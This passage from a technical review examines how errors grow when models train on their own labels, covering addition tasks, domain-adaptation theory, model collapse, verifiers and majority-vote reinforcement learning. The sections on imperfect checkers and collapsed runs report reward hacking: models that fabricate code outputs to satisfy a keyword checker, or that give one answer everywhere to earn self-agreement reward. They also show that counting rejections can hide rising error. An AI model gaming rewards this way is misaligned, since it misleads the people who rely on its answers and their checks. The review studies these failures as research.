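Solving the pieces separately and joining the answers works better when the joining rule is always valid, provided that the correct split is available and the extra model calls are practical. For addition, the rule fails on most test sums, and the trained model does better because it has learned to handle them. This is the strongest sign that self-training on composed labels can teach a model more than the rule used to build them.

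### Imperfect labels before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the model try many answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Shin and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their method learns from differences in reward between answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Brief training on composed labels can solve this by getting the model to produce some correct answers.

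They first tried this on chains of five string operations, such as rotating the letters or changing their case. A small transformer learned chains of one and two operations, then labelled 512 longer chains step by step, and 77.0% of the labels were correct. After 24 training updates on these labels, it solved 11.5% of new chains in one pass, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.2%. Without those updates, reinforcement learning stayed at 0% even after generating twice as much text.

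For Python programs that combine three functions, 94.1% of the labels were correct. The warm-up led to 55.6% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for reinforcement learning alone, which sometimes found correct programs without help. The warm-up's main advantage was halving the amount of generated text needed.

Wrong labels are less dangerous in this arrangement because, after the warm-up, the model no longer relies only on its own labels. The reward depends on true answers, which also makes the arrangement unsuitable for problems whose answers nobody can check. On the string task, composition still worked better for answering than for training. The first model solved 77.3% of the test chains when it handled the operations one at a time.

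## What theory says about errors that pass from round to round

Whether errors grow depends on how many old mistakes each new model inherits and how many new ones it makes because the problems are longer. Let $e_r$ be the share of wrong self-labels in round $r$. The simplest rule that combines the two is

$$e_{r+1} = a\,e_r + b.$$

Here $a$ measures how strongly old errors carry over, and $b$ is the error rate the added length would cause even if every earlier label were correct. The table shows the share of wrong labels when $e_0 = b = 0.1\%$.

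| $a$ | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.1 | 0.8% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| 1.5 | 2.1% | 17.1% | All labels wrong |

If $a$ is below 1, the effect of old mistakes shrinks each round, and the error rate settles at $b/(1-a)$. If $a$ is above 1, even a tiny starting error grows until the run fails.

The rule is only a teaching device, and in a real run both $a$ and $b$ would change from round to round. But it shows that an injection experiment can measure $a$, because when we compare runs with and without injected errors, $b$ cancels out and the gap between them is multiplied by $a$ each round. After five rounds, $a = 0.5$ leaves 3% of the original gap, while $a = 1.5$ makes it 7.6 times as large.

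The rule can't produce the noise threshold that Lee and colleagues observed, because $a$ is the same for large and small errors. A threshold requires errors to carry over more strongly when they are more common. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that

$$e_{r+1} = 0.5\,e_r + 5\,e_r^2 + 0.001.$$

If new errors arrive at 0.1% per round, an error rate of 8% falls to 3% in five rounds, while one of 12% rises to 61%. The tipping point is 9.8%. If new errors arrive at more than 1.25% per round, the run collapses from any starting error rate.

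### Problems that change gradually

The closest general theory comes from work on classifiers that adapt to slowly drifting data. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tested self-training on the task of classifying American yearbook portraits by gender. A model trained on labelled photos from 1905 to 1935 got 98% right on other photos from those years, but only 75% on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the latest photos raised this to 77%, while self-training through the intermediate years in order raised it to 84%.

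This is the addition loop with years in place of digits, except that each new model trains only on the newest self-labels. For one step from old data $P$ to new data $Q$, Kumar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\theta', Q) \le \frac{2}{1-mR}\,L(\theta, P) + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

$L$ is a loss between 0 and 1 that penalises wrong answers and right answers given with too little confidence. $\theta$ is the old model and $\theta'$ is the new one. $m$ is the furthest any input moves between $P$ and $Q$, and $1/R$ is the margin, the distance that training is meant to keep between the data and the decision boundary. $\alpha^*$ is the best possible loss on the new data. The last term is the sampling error from $n$ examples, where $B$ limits the size of the inputs.

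In the recursion, $a = 2/(1-mR)$ and the other terms make up $b$. The denominator accounts for the shift. An input that ends up on the wrong side of the boundary after moving by at most $m$ must have been close to it before, so its loss was already at least $1-mR$. That limits the share of wrong labels to $L(\theta,P)/(1-mR)$. Learning from those labels can then double the error, which accounts for the 2 in the numerator.

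Since $a$ is at least 2, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$. Even with no shift and unlimited data, a starting loss of 0.1% gives a bound of $2^{11} \times 0.001 \approx 2$ after ten steps, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

A bound can overstate the actual loss, but Kumar and colleagues also construct a sequence of datasets on which the loss at least doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled data. At that rate, a loss of 0.1% could reach 50% in about 20 steps. Exponential growth is therefore possible, though the example doesn't show that it is typical.

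Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying:

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

The starting error is $\varepsilon_0$, and $\Delta$ is the average distance between consecutive datasets. The $O$ notation omits constant factors, and $\tilde{O}$ also omits logarithmic factors. In the recursion, this corresponds to $a = 1$, and the shift size and sampling error determine $b$.

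The linear bound covers more kinds of loss and more ways of measuring distance than the exponential one, as He, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, an extended version of the work. It therefore doesn't come from stricter conditions on the loss or the shift.

Both results can hold because the slope of the linear bound depends on the size of the shift. Kumar and colleagues allow every input to move by almost the full margin. Under the lemma behind the linear bound, a shift that large can raise the loss by about $\sqrt{R^2+1}/R$, which is more than 1, in a single step. The linear bound then rules out nothing, not even a loss that doubles every two steps. It becomes useful when the shifts are much smaller than the margin. Splitting the same total change into twice as many steps leaves $T\Delta$ the same but squares the factor of at least $2^T$ in the exponential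 bound.

The labels probably account for part of the difference too. In Wang and colleagues' formulas, the new model learns to match the old model's raw output, so it can stay close to the old model. Kumar and colleagues keep only the predicted class and require the new model to be confident about it, which can move the boundary. They want it to move because, in their experiments, accuracy on the portraits dropped from 84% to 77% without regularisation, which limits the size of the weights and so enforces the margin.

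Addition doesn't meet the assumptions of either theorem. Both concern yes-or-no classification of points in a space of fixed dimension, while addition problems have many possible answers and vary in length. The exponential bound also requires linear classifiers. The linear bound requires that small changes in the input have small effects on the output, but changing one digit in a sum can change the whole answer.

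An experimenter also can't make the steps as small as the theory calls for, because no problem length falls between 11 and 12 digits. Mixing the two lengths doesn't help under the distance measure that Kumar and colleagues use, because some inputs still have to go from 11 digits to 12 in one step. When they changed image data by adding more and more pictures from the final dataset, gradual self-training brought no benefit.

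Addition does fit one assumption, since a single rule gives correct sums at every length. For a model able to represent that rule, $\alpha^*$ would be zero. In the classification theory, when $\alpha^*$ is zero, a model that starts with zero loss and has unlimited data keeps zero loss throughout. Errors in addition must therefore come from imperfect learning, since the task has no unavoidable error.

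### What a new model does with wrong labels

The factor of two in the exponential bound also appears in a result about a single round. Shin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new model's error rate on the kind of problems it trained on satisfies

$$R(f_{\text{new}}) \le 2\rho + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2n}} + \tau.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of wrong labels, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of different models training could produce, and $n$ is the number of examples. The last term, $\tau$, measures how far training falls short of the best possible fit to the labels.

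The labels are wrong on a share $\rho$ of the problems. If training finds the model that fits the labels best, that model disagrees with them no more often than correct addition does, which is on a share $\rho$ of the problems, apart from sampling error. The model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the label or where the label is wrong, so its error rate is at most $2\rho$.

Suppose that 3% of the labels skip a digit. A model that learns correct addition despite them has an error rate of 0% on new problems, while one that reproduces the labelling model's mistakes exactly has an error rate of 3%. In the worst case, the new model also skips a digit on another 3% of problems, whose labels were right, for a total of 6%. At a fixed length, $a$ for one round can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 2, depending on how the model generalises from the wrong labels.

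This bound can never guarantee an improvement for direct self-labels, because $\rho$ is then the current model's own error rate and the bound is at least twice that rate. It can guarantee an improvement for composed labels, but only if they are wrong less than half as often as direct answers, so being slightly more accurate is not enough.

Addition roughly meets the theorem's assumptions. New problems can be drawn independently, a transformer can plausibly represent correct addition at a given length, and $\tau$ can't exceed the share of training labels that the new model gets wrong. But if every setting of 14.2 million 16-bit parameters counts as a separate model, reducing the sampling term to one percentage point would take about 3 trillion examples. The addition runs used tens of thousands of new examples per round, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee for them, although the reasoning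 behind the $2\rho$ is still useful.

More importantly, the bound applies only to new problems from the same distribution as the accepted training examples, so a bound for 11-digit sums doesn't cover 12-digit ones. A model could add perfectly up to 11 digits and answer 0 to everything longer without violating it. Shintani's tiny transformer, trained only on two-digit sums, came close to this. The loop works only if the model generalises one step beyond its training data, and a general bound on learning from noisy labels doesn't guarantee that.

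### Reaching the next length

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can supply that missing step on a task called state tracking. The task resembles following a ball hidden under one of several cups. Each action rearranges the cups, and the model then writes down the ball's position. Longer problems have more actions.

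The transformer's attention layer has to find the next action and the current position in the prompt, and its feed-forward layer then has to compute the new position. As the number of actions grows, the attention layer has to filter out more irrelevant material, but the feed-forward layer's calculation stays the same.

Attention is hard to train in the cup game because many different rearrangements move a ball from the second cup to the third, so the model can attend to the wrong action and still write the right answer. Training therefore only weakly favors attending to the correct action. The attention the model learns works on problems up to twice as long as those in training, but not on much longer ones. If only one action leads from each position to each other position, this ambiguity disappears, and training on problems with one or two actions is enough for the model to solve much longer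 ones.

The self-training procedure for the harder case works as follows:

1. Train the feed-forward layer on problems with one action and true answers, then freeze it.
2. Train the attention layer on problems with two actions and true answers.
3. Let the model label problems with four actions, and retrain only the attention layer on these self-labels.
4. Double the number of actions and repeat.

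After each stage, the model solves problems twice as long as those it has just trained on, with an error rate per step that shrinks towards zero as the vocabulary grows. The number of stages needed to reach the longest possible problem grows logarithmically with vocabulary size. In experiments with rearrangements of five items, repeated doubling also let the model solve longer problems.

Several features keep the self-labels accurate. The model learns the rule for applying an action entirely from true answers, and the layer that holds the rule is frozen, so a wrong self-label can't damage it. Each doubling stays within the range where the current model is almost perfect. The model also labels with its most probable answer, so the label is fully correct even if the model gives the right position only 99% probability. In the later stages, the training loss covers only the second answer in each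 problem, so a label depends on just two of the model's steps, however long the problem is.

In the recursion, $b$ is close to zero at every stage and there are hardly any old errors for $a$ to multiply. The theorem therefore applies to a loop in which an avalanche cannot start. It doesn't establish whether the loop would recover if 2% of the labels were wrong.

The accuracy in the theorem is also an average over single steps, each with the correct earlier steps in the prompt. Even rare mistakes would add up over a long problem, but in the proof the error per step becomes small enough to prevent this.

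The theorem doesn't cover reverse addition. Addition resembles state tracking, with the carry as the state and each pair of digits as an action, but any pair that doesn't add up to 9 erases the earlier state, while rearranging cups never does.

Because of this difference, a single mistake should do less damage in addition than in tracking the ball. Once a model loses track of the ball, it gets every later position wrong unless it makes another mistake. A wrong carry usually stops causing errors after a column or two.

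Other differences make addition harder. In the state-tracking task, every step has a unique variable name that attention can match, much like the index hints in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary addition reuses the same ten digits. Lee and colleagues also trained their whole model on self-labels in every round, so wrong labels could damage both the rule for adding a column and the search for the right digits.

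### What the original data can correct

The addition loop has one safeguard that the classification theory lacks, since the correct short sums stay in the training data. Research on model collapse explains why true data can help. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) study a simple language model that estimates how likely each token is to come next in a given context. In every round, a share $\alpha$ of its training data comes fresh from the true distribution, and the rest comes from the previous model. If each round has $n$ examples, the expected squared error $R_t$ follows

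$$R_t = R_0 + \frac{n-1}{n}(1-\alpha)^2 R_{t-1}.$$

This is the recursion with $b = R_0$ and $a$ slightly below $(1-\alpha)^2$. Without fresh data, $a$ is almost 1 and the error grows towards $n$ times its starting value. With 10% fresh data, the error levels off at about 5.3 times its starting value, and with 50%, at about 1.3 times. If the amount of data also grows without limit from round to round, any fixed share of fresh data eventually brings the error to zero.

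Keeping old data helps less than adding fresh data. Bakshi and Chakraborty cite earlier work on accumulating data to prevent collapse, but state that accumulation can't improve the model over time because it adds no new information about the true distribution.

The addition loop's share of older data is the wrong value for $\alpha$ in this formula, because the correct sums in $D_0$ are true data for short problems only. For 40-digit sums, $\alpha$ is zero in every round, however many 10-digit sums the model trains on.

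A rule that adds correctly up to 16 digits but skips a digit in anything longer fits a $D_0$ of 1- to 16-digit sums as well as true addition does, so no amount of training on $D_0$ provides evidence against it. If the self-labels contain the same mistake, the skipping rule can fit the whole dataset better than true addition. By contrast, a model that skips a digit at every length also gets the short sums wrong, so training on $D_0$ pushes it to stop.

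Retained short sums therefore protect against errors that appear at all lengths. They help against errors specific to longer sums only if one rule for all lengths is easier for the model to learn than a separate rule for long sums, which depends on the model and its training, not on the data.

Addition also breaks a more basic assumption of the collapse model, which is that errors arise when a finite sample gives slightly wrong frequencies for uncertain tokens. In an addition problem, only one next token is correct, so the formula for the starting error gives $R_0 = 0$. In the model, the error then stays at zero forever, with or without fresh data. The mistakes in the addition loop begin when the model being trained has to generalise to contexts that never appeared in training. The collapse model leaves out this kind of generalisation and estimates a separate distribution for each context.

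Self-training may also help by averaging out noise in the original labels. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyse this in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, using linear regression with more parameters than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. Each later model learns only from new inputs labelled by the previous model, with no added noise.

They split the error into two parts. One is random error, mostly from the initial noise, which shrinks because each new model preserves only part of the previous one. The other is forgetting, which grows because the same process also removes part of the true signal. In their simplest case, the signal lies along one direction in which the inputs vary $s$ times as much as in any other. If the signal has strength $r^2$ and there are $1+\kappa$ times as many parameters as examples, the error from forgetting after $t$ rounds is

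$$B_t = r^2 s\left(1 - \left(\frac{s}{s+\kappa}\right)^{t+1}\right)^2.$$

The initial noise shrinks by a factor of $1+\kappa$ per round, although the random choice of new inputs adds a little error back. With $s = 25$, $\kappa = 1$, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the total error falls from 4.07 to 1.09 in three rounds, then climbs to 1.55 by round 6 and 3.11 by round 10, so stopping after three rounds would be best.

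So performance can improve at first and then decline even though nobody adds wrong labels. But addition meets few of the assumptions. Its starting labels are correct, so there is no initial noise to remove, and its original data remain available. The regression problem also stays equally hard from round to round, unlike addition, and a transformer isn't a linear model.

The result most likely to apply here is that the model loses weak signals first. When adding numbers, long carries might be such a signal. That would fit the forward-addition model, which was accurate on random sums but weaker on long carries. But no experiment shows that this model was ever better at long carries, so it may never have learned them.

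### What a filter leaves behind

If retained data can't correct mistakes on long sums, a filter has to keep those mistakes out of the training data. The ideal filter accepts only correct answers. Liu and colleagues analyse this case for language models that train only on those of their own answers that an external checker accepts. Mistakes then leave the model with less training data, but none of them enter it.

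Leaving out the smaller terms, their guarantee for the next round has the form

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{k}{\sqrt{x}},$$

where $x$ is the current share of correct answers and $k$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of questions $n$ grows. A better model gets more answers accepted, which gives the next model more to learn from. With $k = 0.2$, the guarantee rises from round to round if the model starts anywhere between 4.4% and 77%, and it levels off at 77%. With four times as many questions, $k$ is 0.1 and the range widens to between 1.0% and 89%.

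This theory also has a threshold, but for a different reason than an avalanche does. Below this lower limit, the model produces too few correct answers to guarantee progress. Shin and colleagues' failed runs on forward addition had a similar shortage, but their models also trained on wrong labels.

The assumptions don't fit the addition loop, which has no checker. Adding one would be easy, but it would make self-labels unnecessary, because a program that checks sums can also supply the correct answers. The theory also assumes that the model has some chance of answering nearly every question correctly. A model that always writes its most probable answer gets a given sum right either every time or never.

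When comparing gradually harder questions with a fixed mixture, Liu and colleagues also assume that the ratio of success rates between neighbouring levels stays within fixed limits during training. In reverse addition, later models can solve almost every problem of a length at which the first model fails completely.

Real filters miss some mistakes. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, model what happens to the mistakes that a filter misses. They study a small model whose answers go to an imperfect verifier. When the verifier rejects an answer, a stronger model supplies a replacement, and the small model trains on it. Let $d_t$ be the share of answers that are wrong and detectable, and $u_t$ the share that are wrong but that the verifier accepts. Their equations are

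$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = u_t - \gamma\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) + \eta\,u_t.$$

In each round, training removes a fraction $c$ of the detectable errors. It also reduces undetected errors, to a degree set by $\gamma$. If the small model also trains on its own accepted answers, this reinforces the undetected errors among them at a rate $\eta$.

Without reinforcement, the detectable errors vanish and the undetected ones settle at $u_0 - \gamma d_0$. This limit is zero only if correcting detectable errors helps enough. With reinforcement, the undetected errors can grow while the verifier rejects fewer and fewer answers.

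Rajput and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier on artificial data. At the start, 33% of all answers were wrong but accepted by the verifier. Training only on corrections lowered the final error to 25%, while also training on accepted answers left it at 30%. With a perfect verifier, the error in delivered answers fell to zero. Judged by the imperfect verifier, the error after training only on corrections was about 5%, not 25%. Undetected errors persisted but didn't grow, because better general performance outweighed the reinforcement of those errors. Some lasting error is almost certain, since mistakes that the verifier accepts are never corrected. The equations remain untested on real language models, because the student models that Rajput and colleagues trained got worse instead of better.

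In forward addition with the length filter, wrong digits and most single missing digits would count as undetected errors. As an invented example, suppose 2% of the model's answers contain a detectable error and 1% an undetected one, with $c = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0$ and $\eta = 0.2$.

| Round | Detectable errors | Undetected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
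| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Anyone who monitored this run by counting rejected answers would see steady improvement, even as the total error doubled. They would have to check some accepted answers against the true sums to notice the problem.

The addition loop only partly meets the model's assumptions. The length filter discards bad answers but doesn't supply correct ones, so detectable errors may fall more slowly than they would with a stronger model's help. The equations also assume that the questions stay the same and that the filter always misses the same kinds of error, but each round of addition brings longer sums and perhaps new kinds of error.

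The successful forward-addition run suggests that reinforcement can be weak in practice. After 60 filtered rounds, the error rate was below 2% at every length up to 70 digits. If 0.1% of answers had undetected errors at the start, reinforcement could have increased that share by at most about 5% per round on average, and by less if longer sums also introduced new errors.

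## Whether the same failure appears in large language models

Many problems have no answer key. One substitute is to ask a language model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a reinforcement-learning loop on this idea:

1. Draw a batch of problems, usually 16, and sample 32 answers to each from the current model.
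2. Take the most common final answer to each problem as its label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model once, so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. Then go back to step 1.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 54, and 14 of the 32 samples give 45, 10 give 54, and the other 8 give various other answers. The label is then 45, the most common answer. The average reward is 14/32, or about 0.44, so the update makes 45 more likely and every other answer less likely, including 54. If the problem comes up again, 45 will probably win by a larger margin.

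He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for this feedback. If a share $p$ of the answers match the majority, and training fully optimises the reward for the current label, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises departures from the current model. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With an illustrative factor of 1.5, the 14 in 32 grows to 86% after five updates and 98% after ten. Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100% if every update raises it and the majority answer never changes. A similar result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also applies to right and wrong answers alike.

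On its own, the theorem predicts that accuracy will plateau, not collapse. If every problem settled on its first majority answer, the model would end up as accurate as its initial majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single sample. Accuracy can fall below that level only if correct majorities become wrong, and the theorem assumes that majorities don't change. Any explanation of a collapse must therefore involve how training on one problem changes the answers to others.

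### Differences from the addition loop

In the addition loop, wrong labels stay in the training data permanently, and the problems get longer every round. Here, the model makes new labels at every update and discards the old ones, and the problems can stay at the same difficulty. It also has no correct starting examples to return to.

The addition model only learns to reproduce a wrong label. The majority-vote update also lowers the probability of every answer that disagrees with the label, so a wrong label directly suppresses the right answer. And unlike the multiplication filter, which compared separately trained models, the majority vote uses samples from one model, so a mistake that model usually makes will usually become the label.

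### Runs that collapsed

Several groups have seen majority-vote training improve a model and then ruin it. Besides the runs by Shafayat and colleagues and by He and colleagues, examples appear in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

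| Model | Training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Shafayat) | 17,398 competition problems | Test accuracy about doubled, peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (He) | The same collection | Early gains, then collapse by about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Rahman) | 1,024 science problems | Temporary gains, then collapse after 500 steps |
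| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (Wang) | 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition | Accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero |

The first two studies each include a second run on the same problems with true answers, a comparison missing from the scatter plot for reverse addition. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, the run with true answers kept improving after the majority-vote run had peaked, so the problems themselves did not ruin the model.

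He and colleagues also checked the rewards against the true answers during training. As the model's answers increasingly agreed with one another, a growing share of its rewards were wrong, and test accuracy fell. They varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward and found that nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The settings mostly affected when the decline happened.

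The collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' study wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. It also explains how correct majority answers can become wrong. The model can learn a single answer that earns the reward on every problem, without having to become more confident in each separate mistake.

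The timing supports this explanation. At 16 problems per step, one pass through the 17,398 problems takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy peaked roughly halfway through the first pass. If that run used the usual batch size and didn't repeat problems within a pass, no problem had come up twice by then, so a wrong vote on one problem could do damage only by changing how the model answered others. In the science run of Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, the model had seen each problem about 30 times by step 500, assuming 64 problems per step, so repeated votes on the same problems could have contributed.

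The AIME run is weaker evidence of growing errors than the fall to zero suggests, because the model had few correct answers to begin with. With 32 samples for each of 30 problems, its initial 0.8% accuracy amounts to about eight correct answers out of 960. Wang and colleagues found that almost all the labels were wrong from the start, while the share of samples agreeing with the majority rose towards 100%. The run therefore shows a model becoming more confident in wrong answers.

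The same study reports more informative results on 1,351 multiple-choice questions from the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro and 83 AMC competition problems that require a written answer. The table shows accuracy before and after standard majority-vote training on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

| Model | MMLU-Pro mathematics | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% → 10.9% | 22.0% → 33.6% |
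| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% → collapse | 18.5% → 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% → 46.0% | 34.3% → 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% → 65.9% | 46.8% → 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% → 76.1% | 43.1% → 52.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the three models that started with the lowest accuracy got worse and the other two improved. On the AMC, all five improved, including models that started at around 20%. One possible reason is that wrong answers match each other more often on a multiple-choice test like MMLU-Pro, so they can outvote the right one more easily. But the listed settings imply about 3,400 training steps on MMLU-Pro and only about 400 on the AMC, so the AMC runs may have stopped before a collapse.

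### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

Majority-vote training often works well for a while even when many votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. One update changes the parameters the model uses for every problem. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems in the batch.

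They calculated the update under majority votes and under true answers, using the same samples from the model. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected updates from votes and from true answers pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

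Whether wrong votes cancel out depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. Let $R$ be the size of the part of the update that points away from the true-answer update, relative to the size of that update. For a batch of $B$ problems, a share $\varepsilon$ of which have wrong labels,

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}.$$

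Here $s_e$ is the typical size of the error from one wrong label, and $\rho_e$ measures how closely such errors align across problems. $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ are the corresponding quantities for the true-answer updates. If the errors don't align, $\rho_e$ is zero and $R$ shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If they do align, part of the error remains at any batch size.

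Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards in two ways. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update kept the correct direction, with a cosine similarity of about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule that rejected long correct answers and accepted short incorrect ones, the similarity fell to 0.29. At about 30%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The result extends the contrast between random and systematic errors seen in addition problems, showing that a mistake must be systematic across problems to do lasting damage.

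Errors in the majority votes behaved like random errors. But those measurements cover only the first 20 steps of training, and even in those steps, training with majority rewards produced a different model from training with true answers. On the 500 problems of the MATH-500 test, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over nine consecutive steps than unrelated errors would.

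This is consistent with the later collapses if the errors begin to align. When a model gives the same answer to everything, its errors are about as aligned as they can be. But the link is a conjecture, because Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run into collapse and the collapse studies did not measure alignment. Measuring $\rho_e$ in the steps just before accuracy peaks would test it.

An injection experiment by Rahman and colleagues also suggests that models can tolerate wrong labels. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to the same problem. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rarer in Qwen's pretraining data. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the experiment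 tests whether the model's own mistakes do harm but not whether they multiply.

### When the checker makes systematic mistakes

A reward can also come from a program or another model that checks answers and sometimes misjudges them. The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that the true result was always known. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with checkers that made different mistakes.

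| The checker's mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses 20% or 50% of its verdicts on right answers, or on wrong ones, at random | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true value | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

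A delayed run eventually catches up with a run that uses a perfect checker. For example, if the checker rejects one format, the model switches to another and keeps learning. A plateaued run improves at first, then stops at a lower accuracy than the run with a perfect checker. When the checker accepted near misses, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so rewards differed too little for the model to learn much from them.

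The two keywords had different effects because the model learned to write different things around them. It put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, but with "python" it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic step by step. By that reasoning, skipping a digit is a dangerous mistake for an addition model to learn, because an answer that skips a needed digit is always wrong.

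The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the model learned to produce more of those wrong answers. A checker whose mistakes mostly fell on one side of the true value caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version that made more mistakes caused only a plateau. The checker's rule stayed the same in all these runs. With majority votes, the labels change as the model changes, which gives errors a second way to grow.

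### Repeated imitation without rewards

Fine-tuning a language model on its own text is closer to the addition loop, since the model only imitates that text. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this strengthens traits such as sycophancy, cynicism about people or superstitious optimism. They used a small set of examples to give a model a trait, then trained a series of new models, each on text from the one before. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.

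In most runs, the trait stayed about as strong or faded. Of 270 runs using free-form documents, only 12 met the criterion for amplification, a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in the fourth round or later. Small changes could reverse the result. One set-up amplified superstitious optimism with 24 starting examples, but the trait almost disappeared with 26.

These models restarted from the same initial model in every round, so only the text carried the trait forward. The addition loop also keeps the weights from round to round, so errors can pass through them too. Roe and colleagues found reliable amplification when they kept the weights and trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers over the initial model's. When they restarted the weights each round, this preference training mostly stopped amplifying traits. These results are better evidence about which kinds of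 training can amplify a habit than about whether arithmetic errors will grow, because the traits aren't right or wrong answers to increasingly hard problems.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, offer a reason why imitation alone may change little. If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and trains on exact random samples from that distribution, its average update is zero:

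$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\nabla p(y)}{p(y)} = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Here $\nabla p(y)/p(y)$ is the update that training on answer $y$ makes to the model's parameters. Each answer appears in proportion to its probability, so the updates cancel on average and the distribution stays the same. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions and trained on its answers for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became more confident. Among the fifth of test answers it was most confident in, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

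Sumit and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to training the model on each answer twice and leaving unlikely words out of the sampling. When they removed both, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed flat, although they ran that test with only one seed. The addition loop departs much further from exact sampling because it always uses the most probable answer as the label and trains on each new label many times. The zero-average argument therefore gives no reason to expect stability in that loop.

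### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the competition problems, about 174, with their true answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same training step as on the other tests, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to find a good stopping point.

They also tried fixed labels, having the original model vote once on every problem and using those votes throughout training. The run stayed stable and performed about as well as one with fresh votes. Fixed labels stop a model from earning more reward by agreeing with its latest habits, whereas with addition problems the worry is that old labels preserve old mistakes. Fixed labels may also limit what a model can learn. In the gradient measurements of Wilson and colleagues, votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones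 but provided much less of the update that true answers would give.

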